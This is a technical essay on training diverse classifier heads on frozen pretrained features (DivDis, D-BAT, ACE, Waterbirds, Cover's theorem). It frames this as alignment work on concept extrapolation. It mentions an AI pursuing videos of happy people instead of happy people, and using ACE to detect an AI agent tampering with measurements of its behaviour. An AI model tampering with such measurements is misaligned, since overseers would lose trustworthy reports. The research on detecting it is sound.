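# Training diverse small classifiers on frozen pretrained features: does it make their disagreements meaningful?

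## Ambiguous labels, disagreeing classifiers and the proposal to freeze the features

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In supervised learning, it learns its rule from examples that people have labelled, but these examples do not always determine which rule is intended. Two rules may fit every label in the training set and still give different answers on new inputs. Diversification methods therefore train several classifiers that all fit the labels but differ on new, unlabelled inputs. A person then looks at some of the inputs where the classifiers differ and picks the classifier with the intended rule.

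The approach works only if a person can recognise the differences between the classifiers. Large neural networks are so flexible that, when trained to disagree, they can do so in ways that have no clear meaning. One proposed remedy is to freeze a large pretrained network and train only very small classifiers on its output.

### Waterbirds with complete correlation

Much of the work on this problem uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing birds from one collection of photographs on scenes from another. The task is to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), the waterbird class combines seabirds such as albatrosses, gulls, pelicans and puffins with waterfowl such as mallards and grebes, and every other bird counts as a landbird. The water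 scenes are oceans and natural lakes, and the land scenes are bamboo and broadleaf forests.

In the original Waterbirds training set, 95 per cent of the birds of each class appear on the matching background. Of the 4,795 training images, 56 show a waterbird on land. Those few images matter because they contradict the rule "water in the picture means waterbird", and a training method can give them extra weight. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) removed all 240 mismatched images, leaving 4,555 in which waterbirds appear only on water and landbirds only on land. The correlation is then complete, since bird and background give the same label on every training image. *AIM* (2025), a paper on interpretable image classifiers, describes a fully correlated Waterbirds as one of the two versions in main use.

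More images of the same kind would not separate the two concepts, and a method that gives extra weight to exceptions would have none to use. Ordinary training tends to produce a classifier that relies on the background. When Lee and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the fully correlated data, it was right on only 7 per cent of test images in its worst group. That is far below chance, as expected of a classifier that uses the background to label birds when the two don't match.

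The problem also occurs in real data. Many chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A classifier can therefore do well on such data by detecting drains, but then do badly on the untreated patients for whom the diagnosis matters.

Two terms are needed from here on. The source data are the labelled training inputs, here the 4,555 matched images. The target data are the unlabelled new inputs, on which the two concepts come apart. For Waterbirds the usual target set is the original validation set, in which half the birds of each class appear on water and half on land. Landbirds make up about four fifths of it, which gives roughly these proportions:

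| Target images | Share | Label by bird | Label by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 40% | landbird | landbird |
| Landbird on water | 40% | landbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on water | 10% | waterbird | waterbird |
| Waterbird on land | 10% | waterbird | landbird |

The two concepts give different labels to half of these images. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, call this share the mix rate, so the mix rate here is 0.5. Some papers report its complement. The "spurious ratio" in Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, is the share of inputs on which two concepts agree, or one minus the mix rate. (The "mix ratio" of Lee and colleagues is a different quantity. It measures how far the source data depart from complete correlation.)

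### Backbones and heads

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The backbone is a large network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called features. ResNet-50, a standard image network that several of these papers use, produces 2,048 of them for each image. The head is a small classifier that takes the features and outputs a label. Most heads are linear, meaning that the head multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and adds an offset:

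score(x) = w · φ(x) + b

Here φ(x) is the feature vector of image x, w is the list of weights and b is the offset. A positive score gives "waterbird" and a negative one "landbird", and a standard formula turns the score into a probability. The vector w is a direction in feature space, and the head splits that space with a flat boundary perpendicular to w. Two linear heads on the same backbone differ only in the direction of w and the position of the boundary.

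Training can adjust the backbone and the heads together, or the heads alone. If it adjusts only the heads, the features are frozen, so each image keeps the same feature vector throughout training. A linear head on a frozen ResNet-50 has 2,049 parameters to train, compared with more than twenty million for the whole network.

### Training classifiers to disagree

Diversification adds a diversity loss to ordinary training. Each step uses a batch of labeled source images and a batch of unlabeled target images. On the source batch, the procedure computes the usual loss for each classifier, which is high when the classifier gives low probability to the correct label. On the target batch, it computes the diversity loss from the classifiers' outputs alone, and this loss falls as the outputs differ more. Training adjusts the classifiers to lower the sum of these losses. The three best-developed methods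 follow this outline but vary in what they count as a difference between outputs.

Lee and colleagues call their method DivDis. For every pair of heads, it penalises the mutual information between their outputs on the target data:

MI = Σ p(a, b) · log [ p(a, b) / ( p₁(a) · p₂(b) ) ]

The sum runs over the four possible pairs of labels. p(a, b) is the share of target inputs to which head 1 gives label a and head 2 gives label b, while p₁(a) and p₂(b) are the shares for each head alone. Mutual information measures how much one head's output helps in guessing the other's. It is zero for a bird head and a background head on the Waterbirds target set, because half the landbirds and half the waterbirds are on water, so the background carries no information about the bird. Two heads that both followed the background would have a mutual information of log 2, about 0.69, the largest value possible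 with two labels.

Lee and colleagues reject a simpler loss that just counts disagreements, because a head and its exact negation disagree on every input while using the same feature. DivDis instead penalizes mutual information, which is as high for such a pair as for two identical heads.

There is a loophole, however. A head that outputs "landbird" for every target image is statistically independent of any other head, and it can still fit the source labels if it treats target images differently from source images. A further term closes the loophole by comparing each head's overall share of labels with a share p(a) that the user expects:

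balance = Σ pᵢ(a) · log [ pᵢ(a) / p(a) ]

The full DivDis objective is the source loss plus λ₁ times the mutual information plus λ₂ times the balance term, where the user sets λ₁ and λ₂. In the running example, no single expected class balance suits both concepts, because a fifth of the target birds are waterbirds but half the backgrounds are water. Lee and colleagues found their results fairly insensitive to this setting.

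D-BAT, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, does ask for outright contradiction. It trains a first model in the ordinary way, holds it fixed, and then trains a second model, with a backbone of its own, to fit the source labels while contradicting the first on the target data. The loss on each target input is

A(x) = −log [ p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) ]

where p₁(0) is the probability that model 1 gives to label 0, and so on. The bracket is the probability that the two models would output different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If both give 99 per cent to "waterbird", the loss is about 3.9. If one gives 99 per cent to "waterbird" and the other 99 per cent to "landbird", it is about 0.02. The procedure averages this over the whole target set, so every target input on which the models agree adds to the loss.

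Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this recovers the missing concept in a simplified setting. Suppose, for example, that model 1 has learned to classify by background and that every target image shows a mismatch, either a waterbird on land or a landbird on water. Model 2 must contradict model 1 on each of them, so it must output "waterbird" for the waterbird on land and "landbird" for the landbird on water. It must also match the labels on the source images. The only rule based on bird and background that does both is to classify by the bird. The proof assumes that every target image is a mismatch, which is not true of the real Waterbirds target set.

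The method of Daniels and colleagues is ACE, short for Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation, and it asks for disagreement on only part of the target data. Two heads that start from different random weights will already differ slightly on some images. ACE finds the images on which they differ most and trains the heads to differ there with more confidence. At each step it computes, for every target image, the probability that head 1 outputs 0 and head 2 outputs 1, and picks the k images with the highest values. It does the same for the opposite pattern. It then treats those patterns as if they were true labels:

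L = (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(0) − log p₂(1) ] + (1/k) Σ [ −log p₁(1) − log p₂(0) ]

The left-hand sum runs over the k images chosen for the pattern (0, 1), and the right-hand sum over the k images chosen for (1, 0). Other target images contribute nothing, so the heads can agree on them without penalty. The procedure sets k from a user-supplied lower bound on the mix rate and raises k gradually from zero during training.

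The two patterns may not be equally common. In Waterbirds, landbirds on water outnumber waterbirds on land by four to one. If a user set the lower bound at 0.5 and divided it evenly, ACE would look for each pattern in a quarter of the target images, but only a tenth are waterbirds on land. For unbalanced datasets like this one, Daniels and colleagues therefore pool the patterns and take the most confident disagreements of either kind. With a batch of 64 target images and a lower bound of 0.1, they take seven images per step.

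### What each loss assumes about the target data

Each of these losses relies on an assumption about how often the two concepts conflict. Daniels and colleagues make this assumption precise by asking when the correct pair of classifiers, one following each concept exactly, minimizes the diversity loss.

For DivDis the correct pair must be statistically independent on the target data. If q₁ is the share of inputs that concept 1 labels positive and q₂ the share for concept 2, this requires a mix rate of

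r = (1 − q₁) · q₂ + q₁ · (1 − q₂)

The formula gives 0.5 whenever at least one concept splits the target data evenly, as the background does in Waterbirds. For a version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with hair colour and gender as the concepts, Daniels and colleagues built a target set with a mix rate of 0.5 but calculated that independence would have required 0.59.

D-BAT requires a mix rate of 1, because any input on which the correct pair agrees adds to the loss. ACE requires only that the lower bound for each pattern of disagreement not exceed that pattern's true frequency. A user can meet this condition without knowing the mix rate by setting the bounds low, but a bound set far too low leaves most of the real conflicts unused. Daniels and colleagues also suggest choosing the bound from the data, by raising it until the loss on held-out inputs jumps, though they admit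 that their threshold for a jump is somewhat ad hoc.

DivDis and D-BAT work under mutually exclusive conditions. At a mix rate of 1, the two true concepts are exact opposites on the target data. This suits D-BAT perfectly, but it gives the concepts the highest possible mutual information, which DivDis is trained to minimize. Benoit and colleagues work through a toy problem where the inputs are points in a square, the classifiers are straight lines, and the first classifier has already learned the wrong concept. When the two concepts conflict on every target point, D-BAT's second classifier is the intended one, while DivDis finds a diagonal that matches neither concept. When they conflict on half the target points, DivDis finds the intended classifier, and D-BAT's second classifier is the negation of the first. In actual training, the source loss would discourage this negation, which gets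 every source label wrong.

Meeting the condition does not guarantee success. Daniels and colleagues point out that ordinary training on the source labels meets it trivially, because without a diversity loss the correct pair is as good as any other. If the condition fails, however, the loss pushes training away from the right answer even when the classifiers have already reached it.

### Choosing among the heads

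Once the heads differ, a few new labels can be enough to choose one. Lee and colleagues rank the target images by how far apart the heads' outputs are, ask a person to label the top few (sixteen by default), and keep the head with the most correct answers. In the bird example, the person would see something like a gull in a bamboo forest. If one head follows the bird exactly and the other follows the background, a single label of this kind shows which head follows the bird.

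Labelling target images at random also works but wastes effort on images where the heads agree. For that case Lee and colleagues derive a number of labels that suffices:

m = 2 (log 2N − log δ) / Δ²

N is the number of heads, Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the runner-up, and δ is the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. If one of two heads is perfect and the other is wrong on half the target images, keeping the chance of picking the wrong head to 5 per cent requires about 35 labels. The paper also describes a method that needs no target labels, in which a person looks at a heat map of the image regions that influence each head and judges whether they are the right regions.

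All of these procedures choose among existing heads. If none of the heads follows the intended concept, the procedures will still select the least wrong one. Labels can show that every head is poor, but they cannot supply one that follows the concept, so Benoit and colleagues treat training as the critical stage.

### Concept extrapolation

Part of the interest in these methods comes from AI alignment, the field that aims to get AI systems to do what their developers intend. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, use the term "concept extrapolation" for carrying a concept over from the examples that taught it to situations where the usual signs of it no longer occur together. They are concerned with the goals of AI systems as much as with classifying photographs. If a system is trained on videos of happy people, at least two goals fit its training, making people happy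 and making videos of happy people. These would lead to very different behaviour once the system is powerful enough to pursue either. Armstrong and Gorman want such a system to detect that its labels fit several concepts, produce those concepts as candidates, and let people choose between them.

*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, gives an early demonstration based on an old and probably invented story about a military network that was supposed to find tanks but learned the weather instead. They fine-tuned a version of CLIP, a pretrained image model, to tell pictures of tanks on bright days from pictures of empty forests on dark days. The resulting classifier sorted new pictures by brightness. Their algorithm then produced a second classifier, and the two pictures on which the classifiers differed most were enough to show that the second one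 responded to tanks. The post is a company's account of its own product. It supports the claim with sample pictures and does not describe the algorithm. ACE, which Armstrong and Gorman co-wrote, gives a published method and formally defines the problem as reproducing the intended concept on the target data, given labels for the source data only.

### The proposal to train only small heads

The losses above reward classifiers for differing, but none of them distinguishes a recognisable difference from an arbitrary one. Daniels and colleagues note as a limitation of ACE that classifiers may disagree based on unrelated features as long as they still fit the source labels. Pagliardini and colleagues saw signs of this too, and had to reduce the weight of the disagreement loss for their larger networks, which could more easily find shortcuts to disagreement.

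The proposal is to freeze a large pretrained backbone and apply the diversity loss only to small heads, usually linear ones, on its features. This is meant to remove the flexibility that makes such shortcuts possible.

Freezing the features is stricter than what the published methods do. DivDis puts linear heads on a shared backbone but trains the whole network. ACE puts two heads on a shared ResNet-50 for images, or on the language model BERT for text. Daniels and colleagues do not state that training adjusts these backbones, but their set-up implies it. D-BAT trains one model while freezing the other, so they give each model its own backbone in the D-BAT comparison runs. D-BAT also trains whole networks. If the backbone can change, keeping the heads small restricts very little, because the diversity loss can reshape the features until two linear heads differ in whatever way is easiest.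 Results for DivDis and ACE are therefore only indirect evidence about the frozen version.

The case for the frozen version can be set out as an argument with four premises.

1. Constraint: small heads on frozen features can produce far fewer labellings of the target data than a large network can, so most arbitrary ways of disagreeing are out of reach.
2. Salience: among the heads that fit the source labels and disagree on the target data, training favours those that follow strong feature directions, the ones along which the features vary most.
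3. Meaning: strong feature directions match distinctions that a person could recognise and apply to fresh inputs.
4. Coverage: the intended concept is among the labellings that some permitted head can produce.

If all four hold, the heads will disagree along lines that people recognise, and a handful of labels will pick out the intended concept.

The constraint premise is about geometry and counting, so in principle one can check it for a given backbone and target set without reference to people. The salience premise is about how training behaves. The meaning premise is about how a network's features relate to human categories, and it is the hardest of the four to derive from anything else. ACE relies on a similar assumption. Its loss pushes decision boundaries into sparsely populated regions of feature space, and Daniels and colleagues assume that the boundaries of human concepts lie there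 too. They appeal to the natural abstractions hypothesis, the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at the same broad categories because the world is organised that way.

The method could fail even if constraint, salience and meaning all hold. For example, one head on the Waterbirds features might follow the overall colour of the scene and another the presence of tree trunks. Both could fit the source labels, and a person could easily name the difference, but neither feature has anything to do with birds. Coverage is meant to rule this out, but as stated it guarantees only that a suitable head exists. For training to find that head, the intended concept must also lie along a fairly strong direction, or other disagreements will satisfy the diversity loss first. "Waterbird" is a reasonable test of this, since a single linear direction would have to separate waterbirds such as puffins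 and mallards from all other birds.

Any restriction that removes arbitrary labellings may also remove the intended one. Pagliardini and colleagues raised this point against an earlier diversification method, by Teney and colleagues in 2021, which they describe as relying on a shared and fixed encoder. They argue that if the pretrained network has already discarded a feature, that feature is effectively lost to every classifier trained on its output. They gave D-BAT's models their own trainable backbones instead, which lets the models relearn such a feature but also lets them disagree in meaningless ways.

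## What makes a disagreement between classifiers meaningful

To judge whether frozen features help, we need a definition of meaningful disagreement that excludes some disagreements. Daniels and colleagues start from a set of human concepts, defined as functions from inputs to labels. They pair each classifier head with one concept and count how often the two differ on the target data. This makes errors measurable, but it takes the human concepts as given. A random labeling of the inputs also fits this definition of a concept, so the definition needs a further condition on what makes a concept human.

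Two heads disagree meaningfully if each has a distinction of its own that meets three conditions:

1. A person can pick up the distinction from a description or some examples and apply it to fresh inputs, without knowing which dataset they come from.
2. The distinction gives the right label on the source inputs.
3. The head's output matches the distinction on all but a small share ε of fresh target inputs.

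How small ε must be depends on the mix rate. On inputs where both heads match their distinctions, the heads disagree exactly when the distinctions do, so errors can change whether the heads disagree on at most 2ε of the inputs. If each head errs on 5 per cent of the Waterbirds target images, this is at most 10 per cent of the images, while bird and background conflict on 50 per cent. At a mix rate of 0.1, the same error rates could remove all disagreement between the heads.

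Neither distinction has to be the intended concept, so heads that follow scene colour and tree trunks also count as disagreeing meaningfully.

### Four kinds of meaningless disagreement

The simplest kind is inversion, which led Lee and colleagues to reject a plain count of disagreements. Suppose one head labels Waterbirds images by the background and another gives the opposite answer on every target image, so it labels a gull over the sea a landbird. A person could easily apply the rule "the opposite of the background", but that rule gets every source label wrong, so it fails the second condition.

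A head can predict the opposite of another head on the target data and still fit the source labels if it can distinguish the two datasets. For example, if only the target photographs are blurred, it might follow the background in sharp photographs and reverse it in blurred ones. Waterbirds has few such differences between source and target images, because the same procedure produced both sets. There are more in datasets such as Camelyon17, a collection of tumour images that Lee and colleagues also use, where the target images come from a hospital that does not appear in the source data.

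This detect-and-flip rule can be hard to tell from the intended concept. Suppose every target image shows a mismatch between bird and background, as in the simplified setting where D-BAT provably works. The bird label is then the opposite of the background label on every target image, so a head that follows the background on source images and reverses it on target images labels every bird correctly in both sets. Exposing the rule would require a target image whose bird matches its background, such as a gull at sea, which the head would call a landbird.

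Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that ACE's heads can disagree based on unrelated features. This is a particular risk in one of their applications, detecting whether an AI agent has tampered with the measurements of its behaviour. All the unlabelled examples there are harder than the labelled ones, so heads could disagree even where the true concepts agree. They suggest that penalising differences between the features of source and target inputs might help.

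A different failure is that a large network can memorise an arbitrary label for each target image, such as "waterbird" for one gull and "landbird" for the next. A person who studied these labels could only memorise them too, and couldn't use them to classify a new photograph.

Finally, a head can mix bird and background. For example, a linear head might add the evidence for a waterbird to the evidence for water and output "waterbird" when the total is high. The two cues agree on the source images, so the head fits every label. On a mismatched image, the output depends on which cue is stronger, so the head would label a large gull in thin scrub a waterbird but a small gull in dense bamboo a landbird. Some mixtures are easy to state, such as "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water. Anyone could apply that rule, so it meets the definition even though nobody intended it. The meaningless mixtures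 are those that depend on the exact strength of each cue.

### Difference, independence and accuracy

The quantities that diversity losses and benchmarks measure do not indicate whether a disagreement is meaningful. The table uses the Waterbirds target proportions to compare four possible heads with one that labels every image by its background.

| Other head | Outputs that differ from the background head's | Mutual information with the background head | Birds labelled correctly |
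|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the bird | 50% | 0 | 100% |
| Reverses the background | 100% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Arbitrary labels, half of them "waterbird" | about 50% | about 0 | about 50% |
| "Waterbird" only for a waterbird on water | 40% | 0.07 | 90% |

Mutual information rules out the reversed head, which would rank first by number of differences. However, it cannot distinguish the bird from arbitrary labels, because both are independent of the background.

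Two heads can also be meaningful without being independent. In the version of CelebA that Daniels and colleagues built with a mix rate of 0.5, about 49 per cent of the target images show dark-haired women, 37 per cent dark-haired men, 13 per cent blond women and 1 per cent blond men. People easily recognise both hair colour and gender, but the mutual information between the two is about 0.04 in these images. Two heads that followed these concepts exactly would therefore score worse on mutual information than a hair-colour head paired with arbitrary labels.

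Accuracy has a similar weakness. The head in the last row of the table labels nine birds in ten correctly but mislabels every waterbird on land. Accuracy on birds also doesn't measure how cleanly a head follows some other concept.

### Many diverse heads, all of them wrong

Training more heads does not guarantee that any of them will be good. Benoit and colleagues consider heads that can give any labels to N target inputs. They claim that, whatever the true labels are, there are 2N − 1 labellings such that each is right on at most half the inputs and any two agree on at most half. This limit on agreement covers both DivDis, whose ideal pair agrees on half the inputs, and D-BAT, whose ideal pair agrees on none.

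Four inputs are enough to see how this works. If the true labels are 1111, the seven labellings are

0000, 1010, 0101, 1100, 0011, 1001, 0110

The labellings 1010 and 1100 agree on only the first and last inputs, and 1010 and 0101 agree on none. Every other pair also agrees on either two inputs or none. Six of the seven labellings contain two 1s and are right on half the inputs, and 0000 is right on none. A user who trained these seven heads would have a very diverse set, but no head would be more accurate than random guessing.

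Together with 1111, the seven strings form a Hadamard code, a set of 2N strings of length N in which any two differ in at least half their places. The code can be adapted to any other set of true labels. If the true labels are 1011, flipping the second digit in all eight strings turns 1111 into 1011 and leaves every pair agreeing exactly where it did before.

The result as stated is slightly too general, because Hadamard codes do not exist for every length. With three inputs, at most four labellings, including the true one, can meet the condition on agreement, but the claim requires six. The result does hold whenever the number of inputs is a power of two, and the conclusion does not depend on the exact count.

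A more important limit is the assumption that heads can label the target inputs freely. Take one Waterbirds image of each kind, in the order landbird on land, landbird on water, waterbird on water, waterbird on land, and write 1 for "waterbird". The landbird on land and the waterbird on water look just like source images. A head that treats similar images alike must therefore label them 0 and 1, and only four of the sixteen possible labellings remain:

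- 0011 follows the bird.
- 0110 follows the background.
- 0010 requires both a waterbird and water.
- 0111 requires either one.

A person could state and apply all four. In this example, a modest restriction removes every arbitrary labelling, which is the appeal of the constraint premise. But the example has only one image of each kind. With many images of each kind, even a very small head can label some landbirds on water differently from others.

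### Linear heads in two dimensions

The toy problem of Benoit and colleagues shows this with points in a square and straight lines as heads. Each point has coordinates x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1. In Waterbirds terms, x₁ can stand for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and x₂ for how much the background looks like land. The intended label is 1 when x₁ is positive, and the background label is 1 when x₂ is negative. The source points fill only the upper-left and lower-right quarters of the square, where the two labels agree. Every line passes through the centre, so each head has only one adjustable number, its angle, and the first head already follows the background.

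Any line that runs through the other two quarters fits every source label. These lines range from horizontal to vertical, and only the two extremes match a single concept, while the rest mix the two. When Lee and colleagues trained DivDis with twenty linear heads on a similar task, the heads spread over this whole range, including the diagonal. The heads do cover the possible classifiers well, as Lee and colleagues say, but most of them match neither concept.

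With two heads, the result depends on the mix rate r. The proof concerns DivDis-Seq, a variant that trains the heads one after the other. Its loss is lowest when the new head agrees with the background head on exactly half the target points. When the concepts conflict on every target point, only the diagonal does this, because it cuts the two mismatched quarters in half. Between mix rates of 0.5 and 1, the angle β between the line and the horizontal axis satisfies

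cot β = (2r − 1) / r

and the head is right on a share 1.5 − r of the target points. At a mix rate of 0.75 the line stands at about 56 degrees and is right on 75 per cent of them. Only at 0.5 does it become vertical and match the intended concept. For DivDis itself, which trains both heads together, Benoit and colleagues offer experiments instead of a proof. It recovered both concepts at a mix rate of 0.5 and missed the intended one at 1.

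The task is about as easy as possible for small heads, because the two features are the two concepts and a head can represent the intended one. The new head still learns a mixture of the two when the loss does not suit the mix rate.

The points in this task fill the square evenly, whereas real concepts may form clusters with gaps between them. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a version with tight clusters in the middle of each quarter. There the diagonal passes through the mismatched clusters, and because ACE requires confident disagreement, it should push the line off them, towards one of the axes. How well this works depends on how clear the gaps between clusters are in the features.

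At a mix rate of 0.5, D-BAT fails on this task by inversion, learning the negation of the background head. It is not obvious why, since D-BAT also penalises source errors. In their proof, Benoit and colleagues concede that the negation violates the source objective but argue that D-BAT still selects it. They assume that heads give probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which makes the disagreement loss −log 0, or infinite, at any target point where the heads agree. They conclude that no source loss can outweigh it. However, cross-entropy, the usual source loss, is also infinite when a head gives the correct label a probability of 0. Since both losses can be infinite, the argument does not show that D-BAT would select the negation.

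To calculate when inversion lowers the total loss, suppose both heads are 99 per cent confident everywhere, and let α be the weight on the disagreement loss.

| New head | Source loss | Disagreement loss |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the bird | 0.01 | 1.97 |
| Negates the background | 4.61 | 0.02 |

The negation has the lower total only if α is above about 2.4. Greater confidence lowers this threshold towards 2 but never below it. Benoit and colleagues say that, in practice, inversion requires an α large enough to enforce disagreement, and they set it to 5 for D-BAT in their tests on digit images. According to Daniels and colleagues, D-BAT's developers found values between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. At weights that small, inversion that sacrifices fit to the source labels is unlikely. The mixture is the more serious problem for small heads because it fits the source labels perfectly.

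Linear heads offer some protection against the detect-and-flip rule. Suppose the task has a third feature that is 0 on source inputs and 1 on target inputs. A linear head can use it only to add a fixed amount to the score of every target input. This may push them all to one label, which DivDis's balance term guards against. The head cannot reverse the effect of the background, because its weight on the background is the same for source and target inputs. A reversal requires a feature that already combines the background with the source-target difference, such as one that responds to water only in target-style images. A trainable backbone can develop such a feature during diversification, but a frozen one has it only if pretraining produced it. A linear head on two or three features also cannot label many points arbitrarily, though this protection weakens as the number of features grows.

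### Testing for meaning

The most direct test compares the heads' predictions with annotated attributes. Daniels and colleagues use test labels to match one head in each pair to the bird and the other to the background, then score both. On the original Waterbirds data, which include the mismatched images, DivDis and ACE (with its lower bound at 0.5) scored similarly on the bird, at 91.0 and 92.8 per cent. On the background, DivDis reached only 72.9 per cent and ACE 90.7, a difference that would not show up in bird accuracy alone. The test covers only annotated concepts, however, so a pair of heads that relied on scene colour and tree trunks would score badly on both attributes.

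Another test is whether the heads keep disagreeing in the same way on target images not used in training. Heads that have only memorised labels should fail it. Daniels and colleagues compute each method's total loss on held-out source and target images. For ACE, this loss tracks test accuracy almost perfectly, while for DivDis and D-BAT the relationship depends on the mix rate. Choosing among D-BAT's models by this loss gave very poor results on the original Waterbirds, which they think is probably because D-BAT can overfit to disagreement itself. Even a clear pass shows only that a head has learned some rule. The diagonal in the square carries over to fresh points, and a flip that depends on one hospital's scanner carries over to fresh images from the same hospital.

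Stability across random seeds measures how consistently networks learn a labelling. Benoit and colleagues took a head's labels, trained two new networks on them from different starting weights, and measured how often the networks agreed on unseen images. On Waterbirds, the networks agreed on 55 per cent of images when trained on random target labels and 84 per cent when trained on the true bird labels. With labels from D-BAT and DivDis heads whose backbones had no pretraining, they agreed on 89 and 91 per cent. But those heads were right on only 25 and 29 per cent of images in their worst group.

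Large networks could in principle produce the arbitrary labellings of the Hadamard construction, but these heads did not. New networks learned the heads' labels more consistently than the real labels. This measure of consistency comes from earlier work by Atanov and colleagues, who found many labellings of ordinary photographs that networks learn reliably but that differ from human categories. Freezing the features would leave these learnable labellings in place if it removed only arbitrary ones.

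Meaningful disagreements can also be unstable across seeds. If the data support several meaningful distinctions, a diversification method may return a different pair of classifiers on each run, with every pair disagreeing in a meaningful way.

In the test closest to the definition, a person studies examples of a head's output and then predicts its output on new target images. The heads should disagree on all of these images, because their shared answers on matched images would inflate the score. The head being predicted should also give each answer equally often. On mismatched Waterbirds images, a head that follows the bird outputs "landbird" 80 per cent of the time, so a person who always guessed "landbird" would be right that often. With twenty balanced images, a person who guessed would get fifteen or more right only about 2 per cent of the time.

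Lee and colleagues suggest using heat maps to choose a head, which is a weaker check of this kind. Their example joins a handwritten digit to a photograph of a vehicle, and the maps show that one head responds to the digit and the other to the vehicle. This is enough to choose between heads that use separate halves of an image. The maps would not expose an inverted head, because it uses the same region as the original, and they do not show what rule a head applies within that region.

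Predictability is not enough, because people would find a head that reverses the background very easy to predict. The same rule must also fit the source labels. The test result also depends on who is predicting. Someone who does not know that puffins are seabirds would mispredict a head that follows the bird perfectly, while a birdwatcher would not.

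## What a small head on fixed features can learn, and what it prefers

Part of the constraint premise is true by definition. A head receives only the feature vector φ(x), so each head must give the same label to two images with identical features. No diversity loss can change this while the backbone stays frozen.

Exact matches are rare, but near matches face a softer limit. Between two images x and x′, the score of a linear head can change by at most

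|score(x) − score(x′)| = |w · (φ(x) − φ(x′))| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖

where ‖w‖ is the length, or norm, of the weight vector and the last factor is the distance between the two feature vectors. Suppose two photographs of gulls lie 0.5 apart in feature space. To give 99 per cent to "waterbird" for one and 99 per cent to "landbird" for the other, a head needs scores of about 4.6 and −4.6. That is a gap of 9.2, so the weights must have a norm of at least 18.4. A head with a norm of 2 could move the score by only 1.

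This limit is only as strict as the limit on ‖w‖. If the weights can grow freely, a linear head can separate any two images whose features differ at all.

### Counting the labellings

A linear head has few parameters compared with a whole network, which makes it tempting to assume that it cannot memorise. In 1965 Thomas Cover published a count that shows otherwise. For N points in a space of d dimensions, the number of labellings that a flat boundary through the origin can produce is

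C(N, d) = 2 · Σ (N−1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to d − 1

An offset, which lets the boundary miss the origin, counts as one extra dimension. The formula requires the points to be in general position, meaning that every set of d or fewer points is linearly independent. The total is the same for any arrangement that meets this condition. Cover and Efron trace the theorem behind the count to Steiner, who proved it for two and three dimensions in 1826.

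Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. Take any labelling of the existing points that a flat boundary can produce. If some boundary that produces it can pass exactly through the new point, then a tiny shift either way puts the new point in either class, and the old labelling yields two new ones. If no such boundary exists, the old labelling yields only one. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one dimension, so the number of labellings that double is C(N, d − 1), and

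C(N + 1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d − 1)

Four points have sixteen possible labellings, and the formula gives these counts:

| Dimensions d | Calculation | Labellings a linear head can produce |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 × (1 + 3) | 8 of 16 |
| 3 | 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) | 14 of 16 |
| 4 | 2 × (1 + 3 + 3 + 1) | 16 of 16 |

The middle row covers straight lines with an offset in a plane. If four Waterbirds images, one of each kind, sit at the corners of a square, with the bird on one axis and the background on the other, a line can produce every labelling except the two that group opposite corners. One of those two labels an image "waterbird" whenever bird and background do not match.

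As the last row shows, a linear head can generally produce every labelling when there are no more points than dimensions. Many vision transformers, a common type of image network, output 768 features, so a linear head can assign any labels to 700 images in general position in that space. A boundary that exists for every labelling, including random ones, gives no reason to expect correct labels on new inputs, as noted on the pattern-recognition site 37steps.

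A head keeps this freedom even when it must fit the source labels. If 500 of the 700 images are source images with fixed labels, a head can fit all 500 and still give the other 200 any combination of labels. A diversity loss could then reach its minimum through arbitrary disagreements.

Waterbirds has more images than a linear head has dimensions, so the head cannot fit every joint labelling of the source and target images. The 4,555 source images and 1,199 target images total 5,754 points, while a ResNet-50 head has 2,049 dimensions (2,048 features and an offset). Orhan's proof also gives the proportion of source labellings that leave the next image free to take either label, which is C(N, d − 1) divided by C(N, d). For 4,555 source images, this is about 81 per cent. The figure averages over every source labelling that a linear head can fit, most of them arbitrary, so it is only a rough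 guide to the real bird labels. It does suggest that a linear head can fit thousands of labelled images and still be able to give a new image either label.

For 2,000 points in 768 dimensions, a linear head can produce only about one in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings, but that still leaves roughly 10⁵⁷⁷ of them. A small head is constrained compared with a large network, but we can infer little from that comparison about whether arbitrary labellings are out of its reach.

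### Limits on weights, margins and dimensions

Cover's count includes every labelling a boundary can produce, however narrowly it separates the images. The count can be lower if the head must also be reasonably confident. Suppose every image must score at least 1 or at most −1, and the weights have norm at most B. Two images with different labels then have scores at least 2 apart, so by the inequality above they must be at least 2/B apart in feature space. With B = 2, any two images less than 1 apart must share a label. If 700 images formed 20 clusters, each less than 1 across, a head could produce at most 2²⁰ confident labellings, about a million, instead of 2⁷⁰⁰.

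A limit exists even without clusters. Let R be the length of the longest feature vector, leave out the offset, and write each label yᵢ as 1 or −1. If a head gives all N images confident scores on the correct side, then

N ≤ Σ yᵢ (w · φ(xᵢ)) = w · Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ) ≤ B · ‖Σ yᵢ φ(xᵢ)‖

Over all possible labellings, the squared length of the last sum averages at most N · R², because the terms that involve two different images cancel. At least one labelling therefore has a sum no longer than R√N. If the heads can produce every labelling, they must produce this one too, which gives N ≤ B · R · √N, or

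N ≤ B² · R²

With B = 2 and R = 5, a linear head can produce every possible labelling for at most 100 images. This maximum does not depend on the number of features, whether 768 or a million. Limiting the head's weights relative to the confidence it must reach keeps it from memorising.

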